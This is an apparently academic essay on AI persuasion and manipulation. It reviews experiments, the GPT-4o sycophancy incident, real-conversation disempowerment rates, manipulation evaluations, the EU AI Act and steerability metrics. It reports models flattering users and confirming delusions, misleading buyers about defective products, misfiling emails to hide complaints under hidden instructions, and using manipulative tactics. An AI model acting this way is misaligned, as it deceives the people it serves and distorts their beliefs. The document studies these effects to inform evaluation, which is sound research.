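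White replies that attention doesn't divide neatly into what we choose to notice and what we can't help noticing, because it also depends on our moods, our motives and what has rewarded us in the past. He adds that most targeted advertising doesn't work, which would be surprising if it controlled people.

He locates the harm in what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse, which begins when a simple measure replaces a richer value in someone's thinking. A person who cares about her health buys a step counter and ends up caring mainly about steps. Another joins Twitter to make friends and becomes preoccupied with his follower count. Since people attend to what they value, the Twitter user then stops noticing things that might have shown him what he was missing. He can still pay attention to them but has little motivation to do so.

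This harm doesn't require the platform to control its users' values. A company can display follower counts without wanting anyone to become preoccupied with them or knowing who will. White adds that advertising can shape what a whole society counts as success or beauty even if it rarely changes what any one person does.

One objection is that White's evidence about advertising doesn't bear directly on the argument he rejects. An app can hold someone's attention until three in the morning without selling her anything. The advertisements' failure shows that advertisers can't reliably steer her, but she may still find it hard to put down her phone. A defender of the control argument could also drop the claim that people can't resist and say only that many find it very hard.

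White's own explanation also needs more evidence. He cites an experiment in which people learned to associate a colour with winning money. The colour later slowed them down when they were looking for something else, even though it no longer signalled a reward. This suggests that rewards can influence what people notice, but White acknowledges that the conditions were very different from those online. The experiment doesn't show that follower counts change what people want from friendship. A platform could test that by hiding the counts from a random half of its new users and asking both groups a year later what they value in their friends.

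## AI assistants: directed persuasion and unplanned effects

An AI assistant can change what people think because someone told it to, because its training rewarded it for pleasing them, or by accident. Suppose a campaign group instructs an assistant to argue for a new railway. The group has chosen the opinion it wants people to hold, and may well succeed in spreading it. If the assistant has instead learned to agree with its users, supporters and opponents of the railway will both become more confident in their views, and nobody will have chosen either result. An assistant might also, by accident, describe large building projects in slightly gloomy terms, so that public support for railways falls over several years without the developer ever finding out.

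### Persuasion towards an assigned position

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studied conversations between 19 language models and 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated it again. Compared with a control group, their agreement rose by 9.4 points on average, and by 11.8 points with the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

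Ana could steer Ben because she knew him so well, but giving the models personal information, such as someone's existing opinion, age and politics, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect. Facts, or claims that looked like facts, helped much more. Models told to concentrate on information moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. But the instruction to concentrate on information also reduced the share of claims by the March version of GPT-4o that were accurate, from 78% to 62%.

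A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human experts. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had three weeks' notice of the issues and could win £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. Their advantage seems to come from volume, since they wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to a debater's speed and message length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

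Even so, the models often failed to persuade. Among people who started out opposed to the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, a higher success rate than that of the con artist who fools two people in five. The effects also faded, with a 12.9-point shift immediately after the conversation falling to 1.9 points five to ten months later. And the researchers paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a chatbot.

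A test of control needs to reverse the persuader's aim on the same issue, which neither study did. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for it or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions.

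Costello and colleagues estimated that the gap between the effects of arguing for a theory and arguing against it was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 for the quarter who were easiest. So even the most resistant group moved, on average, in the direction the model was assigned to argue. People who trusted AI moved further, and people who used it often moved less. But each participant heard only one side, so we can't tell from the experiment how many individuals would have moved in whichever direction the model argued.

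The control was also imprecise. The conversations changed people's belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would share it. Arguing against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by at most 9 points with any model, even though several models changed private beliefs about equally in both directions.

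In another experiment too, changing people's opinions was different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two studies, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, so a campaign that can control what people think of a petition does not thereby control whether they sign it. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinions and the worst of eight ways to get them to sign.

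The person who writes the instructions doesn't have full control either. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to argue for conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of arguing for a theory to 4.6 points, but made little difference to the effect of arguing against one. Developers decide how a model is trained and which instructions it follows, so they can make some aims much harder to achieve than others.

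### Flattery that nobody asked for

Developers train assistants partly by having the model write several answers to a question, scoring them, and adjusting the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. The score can combine many things, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it.

Suppose Leo asks whether he should spend his savings on opening a candle shop, which would be a mistake. A candid answer scores 0.9 for quality, and 60% of users would give it a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores only 0.7 for quality, but 85% would give it a thumbs-up. If the total score is quality plus approval multiplied by a weight, w, the flattering answer wins when

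0.7 + 0.85w > 0.9 + 0.60w

which is true whenever w is greater than 0.8. Nothing in this formula is about candles. The training that encourages Leo to open his shop would encourage another user to close hers, if that was what she hoped to hear. You could know everything about the developer's aims and still have no idea what Leo will end up believing, whereas you could make a good guess if you knew what he believed already. It is as if the voters in the mayoral game had filled in the slips themselves.

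Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Besides praising users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

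That account describes how the model behaved, but the best evidence of effects on people comes from experiments. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* first tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models' responses contradicted that judgment in 51% of cases. When people later used an assistant to discuss their own quarrels, flattery raised their sense of being in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to make amends by about half a point. The flattering assistant also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these effects.

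People tend to like being flattered by an assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave a strongly flattering assistant 4.47 out of 5 for respect and a deliberately objective one 3.66. They exchanged about the same number of messages with each, so a developer looking only at conversation length might have missed the difference. Ratings of the study's ordinary assistant, which wasn't instructed to flatter, didn't differ significantly from those of the flattering ones.

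### Rates in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm of this kind in ordinary use. The study, led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used an Anthropic model to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with the company's assistant, Claude, during a week in December 2025. The researchers counted a conversation as disempowering if it led someone to believe something false, make a value judgement that wasn't really theirs, or act against their own values. Transcripts seldom show what a person went on to think or do, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these outcomes.

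They found severe potential to distort someone's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048% there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that the user had acted against their own values. The last two figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets taking the assistant's advice may not come back to say so. The rates are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software.

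Claude rarely made up the distorted beliefs. More often, the user suggested one, such as that colleagues and the police were working together to stalk them, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. As in Leo's situation, the assistant made the user more certain of an idea that came from the user, but here the danger was much greater.

Sharma and colleagues also compared these conversations with users' ratings. Conversations with at least moderate potential for harm got more thumbs-up than average, and so did those in which people had adopted a distorted belief. Those in which people had acted against their values got fewer, probably because many of these people had already expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to harms only when people notice them. Yet training on preferences needn't make disempowering answers more common. When the researchers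 picked the answers scored highest by a model trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed.

In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may be due to new models, to changes in who was using or rating Claude, or to people becoming more willing to confide in it.

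### Drift

Gradual change is harder to study than persuasion because there is no assigned aim to compare the result with, and each step may be too small to notice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In one of them, the researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, and measured how their attitudes to their own relationships changed over time. The title states the main finding. The researchers chose the flattery, but an assistant can be designed to flatter without being meant to put people off their friends. A person can get used to an assistant that always takes their side, and then find it more tiring to talk to a sister who doesn't.

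Political opinions may shift in the same unplanned way. Hackenburg and colleagues note that everyday conversations with chatbots can change people's political views, and cite research by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots that nobody had prompted to persuade. The evidence on writing is more anecdotal. Sharma and colleagues found that some people asked Claude to write complete messages to partners and relatives, and seem to have sent them unchanged. Some regretted it, and the study reports the phrase "it wasn't me". If millions of people did this, the ways they apologise or break up might become more alike. But the study looked at conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether this is happening.

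Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries about a similar process in people who use chatbots for therapy. A chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Testing answers one at a time would probably miss this.

### Where the accounts disagree

The main accounts of manipulation and mental interference give different verdicts on these influences:

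| Account | Arguing for a theory the influencer thinks false | Flattery learned from approval | Accidental drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control requirement | Coarse control | No control over beliefs | No control |
| Attempt | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Indifference | Manipulative | Probably manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Mental interference | Depends where the process starts | Depends where the process starts | Only if small changes add up |

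The first column doesn't show that accounts of manipulation disagree about persuasion towards the truth. Suppose a health agency tells an assistant to talk people out of a false theory by whatever means work, and the assistant happens to use only true and relevant facts. On Noggle's 1996 account, the agency hasn't acted manipulatively, because it isn't trying to lead anyone astray. On Klenk's account it has, because it would have accepted irrelevant facts just as readily if they had worked. The control requirement doesn't help decide between the two accounts. GPT-4o had about as much control when it argued against conspiracy theories as when it argued for them, so if only one of these is manipulation, something other than control must explain why.

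The main dispute about flattery is whether manipulation requires an intention. Nobody tried to make Leo overconfident, so accounts based on attempts don't apply. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) discusses a similar case, in which someone uses software that tests versions of a web page and automatically keeps the most effective one. If the winning page tricks customers, its owner may have acted manipulatively, even though she only wanted a page that sold things and never thought about how it would do so. Training on approval also keeps whatever works. However, OpenAI rewarded correct answers as well as popular ones, so it wasn't completely indifferent to whether answers were correct. Perhaps an answer is manipulative on this account when it wins because people like it, despite being worse, as the candle shop answer did.

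Whether flattery interferes with Leo's mind, in Douglas's sense, depends on which process has to be sensitive to reasons. The assistant would have praised the shop however bad the plan was, so the whole process that led from the assistant to Leo's new confidence was not sensitive to reasons. But Leo's own thinking may have been sensible, since he took the praise for an honest opinion and would have ignored it if he had known it wasn't. The conspiracy experiments suggest that people who hear false evidence are often in this position. When a second conversation corrected the false claims from the first, belief fell by 19 points, below its original level, as we would expect if people had been responding to what they took to be evidence.

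If only the process inside the person's head matters, neither Leo nor these participants suffered mental interference, and their complaint is that they got bad advice or heard lies. If the whole process matters, most successful lies are also mental interference, and the right would cover much more than electrodes, drugs and conditioning.

Klenk excludes purely accidental influence from manipulation. So if the gloomy descriptions of building projects serve no purpose, only mental interference could apply to them, and a single gloomy answer is surely too trivial to count. Three years of such answers might change someone's outlook considerably. Whether that is a significant interference depends on whether we may add the answers together, like small doses of a drug. With a drug, though, one person usually gives all the doses and knows about them.

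### Knowing about an effect and leaving it in place

A developer's position changes once it learns of an unplanned effect. By its own account, OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, but its pre-release checks did not test for it. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and the company released the update. By Sunday, two days after completing the release, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full withdrawal of the update on Monday.

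OpenAI could have withdrawn the update as easily on Friday as on Monday, but it had no reason to until it discovered the problem. From then on, it could decide whether the flattery continued. That gave the company on-off control over how the model treated its users, but not control over what those users came to think, since it couldn't have chosen whether Leo opened his shop.

Suppose two developers discover that their assistants flatter users, and neither fixes it. One keeps the flattery because flattered users are more likely to renew their subscriptions. The other keeps it because the engineers who could fix it are busy with something else. The first is exploiting its users, while the second is neglecting them. On Klenk's account, the first is also a much clearer case of manipulation, since the flattery now stays in the product because of what it achieves. Control can't explain these differences,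 because both developers know the same facts and are equally able to remove the flattery.

Both developers are doing more than failing to help, because each built and still runs the system that gives the flattering answers. Each is less like a passer-by who ignores an accident than like a doctor who keeps prescribing a drug after learning about a side effect. We blame the doctor because she knowingly exposes her patients to a risk that they haven't accepted and that she could remove. Our blame doesn't depend on whether she can choose which patients get the side effect or how badly. Graff's comparison with a negligent housing company fits for the same reason.

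Users who keep giving flattering answers a thumbs-up have not thereby agreed to be misled by them, though the developer might cite those ratings as evidence that they accepted the risk. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the people who had adopted distorted beliefs also gave high ratings. An adult has a better claim to have consented if he is told that an assistant will take his side whatever he says and he picks it over a candid one.

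More control can still matter in one way, by removing excuses. A developer that could switch to a candid version of its assistant overnight has little excuse for keeping a flattering one. If it can stop the flattery only by withdrawing a model that people rely on for medical questions, it may be right to keep the model running for a few weeks while it works on a repair, provided that it warns its users.

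However, blame can't depend only on what a developer knew, because a developer could then avoid it by never looking for its product's effects. Krook argues that such problems are foreseeable after so many troubled chatbot launches, and OpenAI had foreseen this one well enough to discuss it. A company that suspects an effect and has the data to check, but chooses not to, is almost as blameworthy as one that finds the effect and does nothing.

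## How evaluations of AI systems should treat control

OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the flattery in GPT-4o because nobody had designed them to detect it. Anyone who tests how an AI system influences people has to choose what to measure, and that choice determines what they can find. They have to decide whether to measure the system's control over the outcome, and what should follow if it has a lot of control or hardly any.

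### Intent as a way to rule out chance

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was written when there was little research on manipulation that a system's designers hadn't intended. It describes manipulation using four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them, and may or may not be harmful.

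Intent in this sense doesn't require a mind. Carroll and colleagues require it to exclude accidents. Systems that learn by trial and error sometimes try things at random. Suppose a recommender tries a new order of posts that happens to show a nervous user several stories about burglaries, and she buys an alarm she can't afford. The influence was covert and harmful, and the sale increased the system's reward, but the system may never do anything like it again. A definition without intent would count this as manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues think such a definition is "somewhat too lax". They point out that even an untrained system with random settings has a tiny chance of behaving as manipulatively as possible.

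Requiring intent therefore excludes flukes, as a control requirement would. But intent depends on how consistently the system behaves, while control depends on how reliably people respond. If a scam chatbot tries the same trick on every user and only one in a thousand falls for it, the chatbot has intent in this sense but very little control over any of its targets.

One way to look for intent is to change what a system's actions achieve and see whether its behaviour changes too. For example, a company might stop rewarding comments to see whether angry posts disappear. Carroll and colleagues take this method from work by Kenton and others. But in 2023 there was no agreement on how to measure intent, and no widely accepted way to demonstrate manipulation by a language model.

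Since then, many researchers have stopped looking for intent. They write an aim into the model's instructions, then measure what the model writes or how it affects readers. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, treat manipulation as a property of a model's outputs and make no claims about the model's intentions. Repetition, rather than intent, then rules out accidents, because a fluke won't recur over thousands of trials. But when researchers supply the aim, they learn less about aims that a model has picked up in training, which were Carroll and colleagues' main concern.

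### Four things to measure

Suppose a bank is testing an assistant that advises customers on their savings. The testers instruct it to recommend the riskier of two funds. They could then measure:

- Attempts: how often the assistant tries to get customers to choose the risky fund.
- Methods: how often it misleads them, frightens them or invents a deadline.
- Effect: how much more they put into the fund than similar customers who didn't use the assistant.
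- Steerability: how far the customers' choices follow the instruction, when the testers tell the assistant to recommend the safe fund to a randomly chosen half of them.

Each measurement matters more to some accounts of wrongful influence than to others.

| Measurement | Accounts that make it relevant |
| --- | --- |
| Attempts | Rudinow; Noggle, 1996 |
| Methods | Klenk; Gorin, 2018; Douglas |
| Effect | Barnhill; Noggle, 2025; Douglas; Graff |
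| Steerability | The control requirement; Benn and Lazar on concentrated power |

No single measurement is enough to apply an account. On Noggle's 1996 account, an attempt is manipulative only if it aims to lead someone astray, so testers also need to know what the assistant was trying to make customers believe. The right Douglas describes protects people against significant changes to their minds through processes insensitive to reasons, so testers have to measure both the method and the effect to detect an infringement. To apply Klenk's definition, testers would have to vary the circumstances, because the definition depends on whether the influencer would have used a different method in other circumstances.

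### Attempts and methods

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which counts attempts whether or not they succeed. The researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of some statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out strongly opposed, and another copy of GPT-4o judges whether each of the model's messages was an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless facts to encouragements to commit violent crimes.

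Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements. For the most harmful ones, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o tried 59% of the time. When the researchers directly asked GPT-4o to help with the same acts, it refused every time. Developers have since released newer models, but the result shows that training a model not to assist with a crime doesn't necessarily stop it from recommending the crime.

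Kowal and colleagues ignore success because an argument that fails with one person might work on someone more vulnerable, or on a few people in a very large audience. That is a good reason to count failed attempts, but a model with hopeless arguments can then score the same as a dangerously convincing one. Having the judge rate the force of each attempt didn't solve this. On a 100-point scale, its rating matched the force the researchers had asked for only about 2% of the time. It was much better at deciding whether a message was an attempt at all, agreeing with the majority of human raters in 84% of cases.

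Zaman and colleagues mainly measured the models' methods, using six models in 13,590 simulated scenarios. In one setting, a model sells a product and a scripted buyer asks it five factual questions, so the researchers can check each answer against the product's true specifications. They varied whether the instructions allowed manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how useful manipulation would be. In the sales setting, the share of false or misleading answers depended mainly on whether the product was good, and much less on the instructions or the potential gain.

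This setting is close to the test that Klenk proposes. Honesty about a defective product would lose the sale, but honesty about a good one helps make it, so an honest answer about a good product is little evidence of why the model gave it. If a model is honest about the good product but misleading about the defective one, it was probably choosing its answers for their effect on the buyer in both cases, which a test using only good products would not reveal.

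In another setting, a model sorts a product manager's email. Its hidden instructions say that messages about a certain subject, such as billing complaints, count against its performance. Claude almost never buried these messages. But when the instructions permitted manipulation, four of the other five models misfiled them more often than harmless messages, by more than 25 percentage points. Whoever writes the hidden instructions can choose the subject, and so has fine-grained control over what the manager sees. No real manager read the inbox, so we don't know how much control they would have over what she thinks.

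How manipulative a model was in one setting barely predicted how manipulative it was in another. The researchers ranked the models by manipulativeness in each of five settings, and the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship. The model that was most manipulative in a debate was the least manipulative when selling. So a developer that tests its model as a debater learns little about how it would behave as a salesman.

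### Effects on people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, measures both methods and effects. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India gave their views on a public policy, divided money between two funds, or chose between two food supplements. Some discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim, such as getting them to put more into one of the funds. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group and told it not to deceive anyone in another. A comparison group read one-sided cards instead of talking to the model.

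An AI judge searched the conversations about policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's responses when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Both groups of participants changed their views on policy more than the card readers did, but there was no significant difference between the two groups, despite the gap in how often the model used the tactics. The tactics made more difference in some other cases. For example, people were more likely to switch to the other supplement when the researchers had told the model to use the tactics.

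Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those in which it vilified other people tended to produce more. These are only correlations, and the model may have resorted to guilt when someone was already resisting. Even so, counting tactics is a poor substitute for measuring effects. Measuring effects also doesn't show whether a model used manipulative tactics, because it can change people's minds with or without them.

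The comparison group's cards argued for one side, so the experiments measure how much more persuasive the model is than a one-sided leaflet, not how much it influences people in total. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health experiments, which may partly explain why the model seemed weakest there. It was most effective in finance. Results also varied by country, and India differed from the UK and the US on nearly every measure. We can't say how much control a model has without specifying the setting and the people, as with Shepherd's darts player, who does well only in his own pub.

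Researchers can also measure how easily people resist an AI system's influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent that was trying to give them a negative belief about one of eight topics. On average, they moved 15.3 points towards that belief on a 100-point scale. Other participants, who saw notices during the conversation pointing out the agent's manipulative tactics, moved only 3.3 points. The notices made the agent's influence far less reliable, but people may still find such influence hard to resist when nobody points it out.

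None of these studies reports steerability as a separate figure. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues come closer, because they report results for arguing in favor of a theory separately from results for arguing against it.

### Three models and one scale

An invented example shows why the direction matters. Researchers are testing how three models affect people's support for a congestion charge, which each participant rates from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The researchers instruct each model to raise support among a randomly chosen half of its participants and lower it among the other half. In a comparison group that talks to nobody, the average rating doesn't change, but the changes in individual ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points.

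Two simple calculations separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of talking to the model at all:

Steering = (change in the upward group − change in the downward group) ÷ 2

Drift = (change in the upward group + change in the downward group) ÷ 2 − change in the comparison group

| Model | Upward group | Downward group | Steering | Drift | Spread of individual changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
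| A | +6 | −6 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| B | +6 | +6 | 0 | +6 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Model A shifts people's views in whichever direction the researchers ask. Model B makes people like the charge more even when it is told to make them like it less, perhaps because it gives everyone the same facts. Model C has an effect that appears only in the last column.

With model C, individual changes have a standard deviation of 18 points instead of 10, so the model must be moving some people. Suppose its effect on each person is unrelated to how that person's rating would have changed anyway. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) then add up, and the standard deviation of the model's effects is

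√(18² − 10²) ≈ 15

If the effects follow a bell curve, model C moves participants by about 12 points on average, in one direction or the other, which is twice as far as model A does. If we don't assume that the two are unrelated, we can't calculate the standard deviation of the effects exactly, but it must still be at least 18 − 10 = 8 points.

Model C's results have several possible explanations. The model might flatter people, so that supporters of the charge become keener and opponents more hostile. The researchers could check this by comparing each person's change with their starting view. The model might also confuse people, as the disruptive influencer did. Or half of the participants might move in the direction the model aims for while the other half move in the opposite direction. The model's aim would then affect every participant, but the effects would cancel out in the averages.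 To detect this, the researchers would have to test the same people on several topics, choosing the model's aim at random each time, and see whether the same people kept moving in the direction it aimed for.

Common designs would miss some of these differences. If the researchers had told the models only to raise support, A and B would both have scored 6. If they had assigned both directions but reported only the average movement towards the assigned aim, B would have scored zero, because its 6 points would count as a success in one group and a failure in the other. C would have scored zero on either design.

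*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measured movement towards a single kind of belief, so its results can't show whether the agent could have moved people the other way. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the model argued for both sides, but the main results combine the two directions. The researchers could use the same data to calculate steering separately.

Even model A has only weak control over individuals. Suppose that both of its groups started with the same average, and that final ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The averages end up 12 points apart. If we pick one person at random from each group, the gap between their ratings has an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 20√2, or about 28.3. The chance that the person from the upward group gives the higher rating is therefore

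Φ(12 ÷ 28.3) ≈ 66%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A model with no effect would score 50%.

The figure rises to about 80% if we compare how much each person changed instead of where they ended up, because people's starting views no longer obscure the model's influence. A campaign that wants to know who will support the charge should use the 66% figure, and a researcher measuring how strongly the model influences people should use the 80% figure. Anyone who reports a model's control over individuals therefore has to say which they mean. On either figure, model A can reliably shift the views of a large group while often having no visible effect on a given person.

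Data from the DISARM experiment look similar. Participants who saw no notices shifted an average of 15.3 points toward the belief the agent was promoting, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 27% of these participants moved away from that belief. We can't tell how much of this spread the agent caused, because the participants who saw notices also talked to it. But the notices cut the average shift by 78%, while the standard deviation was still 22.6 points, which suggests much of the spread had other causes.

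### The European Union's legal test

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act already prohibits some manipulative uses of AI. As quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, it covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques if "the objective, or the effect" is to materially distort the behavior of a person or group. Significant harm must also be reasonably likely, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

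The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, list the objective-or-effect condition among the ban's main components.

The condition covers an objective "or" an effect, so a company can meet it by setting out to distort people's behaviour or by distorting it unintentionally. Neither requires the company to be able to choose a different distortion. If models A and B used the same deceptive technique and did the same harm, it would be no defence that B could not be steered. The word "purposefully" may still require intention, but it describes the manipulative techniques, not the resulting distortion.

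Laws on market manipulation also differ on intention. According to Carroll and colleagues, manipulation must be intentional under United States law but not under United Kingdom law.

Recital 29, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the AI Act, refers to the control of both the target and the company behind the system. On the target's control, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers subliminal techniques even when people know about them but can't resist their effect. The company may be the provider, which develops the system, or the deployer, which uses it. Under the recital, we may not be able to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion results from factors outside the system that the provider or deployer doesn't control. These are factors that they couldn't reasonably have foreseen and so couldn't mitigate.

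This is not a control requirement in the sense of reliability and grain. Suppose an assistant truthfully tells savers that their bank is sound. That morning, a false rumour spreads that banks are paying AI companies to reassure people, so the assistant's message makes the savers panic and withdraw their money. The rumour came from outside the system, and the provider could hardly have foreseen it. But flattery that a model has learned in training comes from the system itself, and the provider can test for it. A court wouldn't need to ask whether the provider could have chosen what Leo came to believe about his candle shop.

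The passage also limits only what we can assume about intention, so it matters more for the "objective" route than for the "effect" route. The recital adds that the provider need not have intended significant harm.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes the EU's rules as defining manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. It argues that testers should also look at methods, because before a release they can observe what a model does much more reliably than they can predict what harm it will cause. The advice is sensible, but the study's results show that testers can't predict the outcome from the methods a model uses.

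### Control as a threshold

A developer that measures steerability could set a threshold and treat only models above it as dangerous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes close to this. It defines a level of harmful manipulation at which a model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm can reasonably be expected. Before releasing a model that reaches this level, the company has to judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The company describes the level as exploratory and says the definition may change substantially.

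The word "systematically" seems to require reliability, and "substantially" concerns the size of the effect. The definition has no requirement for how precisely a model can choose the outcome, so a model that could push people towards only one harmful belief might still qualify.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the threshold. In a study with 610 participants, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it wasn't significantly more effective at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. The company concluded that the model hadn't reached the threshold. It based this conclusion mainly on the model's effects, because the threshold is about what someone could achieve by misusing the model.

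A threshold that includes reliability makes sense for misuse. A propagandist gains little from a model whose effects are unreliable, and a developer that treated every slight influence as an emergency could never release a model. Steerability also matters because the propagandist needs the model to push people in the direction he chooses.

A control threshold works badly as a general test for wrongful influence. Models B and C would pass it, however many people they affected. Suppose that instead of rating a congestion charge, the participants rated their willingness to stop taking a prescribed drug. Model B would make them more willing to stop even when instructed to discourage them from it, which is surely worse than a model that follows its instructions. GPT-4o's flattery would probably have passed too, because nobody could have used it to give Leo a belief of their choice.

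Low steerability can also be a good sign. GPT-5.2 usually argued against conspiracy theories even when instructed to promote them. This fits model B's pattern, but here the drift was towards the truth, and the model's failure to follow instructions was a safeguard. A tester who saw only a steering score of about zero couldn't distinguish GPT-5.2 from the model that puts people off their medicine.

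Finally, it is hard to say where the threshold should be, because the same score could be harmless or alarming depending on whether the concern is harm to a person or power over a population. Model A's 66% is well short of control over any individual, but it might be very useful to a campaign with ten million listeners.

### Control as a measure of severity

A developer could instead use control to decide how serious an influence is. This fits the graded version of the control requirement and avoids a sharp cut-off. It also has some appeal when two influences do the same harm but someone can steer only one of them, because that person can use it again for other purposes.

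But this is a reason to worry about what may happen next, and it doesn't show that the people already affected have a stronger complaint. Owen's three days of irritability would have been no harder to bear if Marta had been able to choose his mood.

It is also unclear how to combine control with the other measurements. Multiplying the size of the effect by the steering score would give model B zero, even if it talked thousands of people out of taking their medicine. Adding the two scores would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how many points of steering are as bad as one point of harm, and no account of wrongful influence provides a way to do that.

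Steerability can also be useful. A public health agency may want an assistant that can present the case for a vaccine well, and a debating coach needs one that can argue for either side. A propagandist would value the same ability. The harm depends on who can give the instructions and what they want, so a severity score that always rises with steerability would penalise ordinary usefulness.

### Control as a separate figure

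The remaining option is to report steerability alongside the other results without using it to adjust them. For the congestion charge, a developer would publish the steering score, the drift, the spread of individual changes, and how often each model used misleading methods. This would keep the three models distinct and let readers find the figure that fits their account of manipulation.

This option requires many participants, because small drifts are as hard to detect as the effects of a political advertisement. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers need about 6,300 people who talk to the model and another 6,300 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting a drift of half a point. Testing one model on one topic would therefore take more people than all nine of the Google DeepMind experiments combined.

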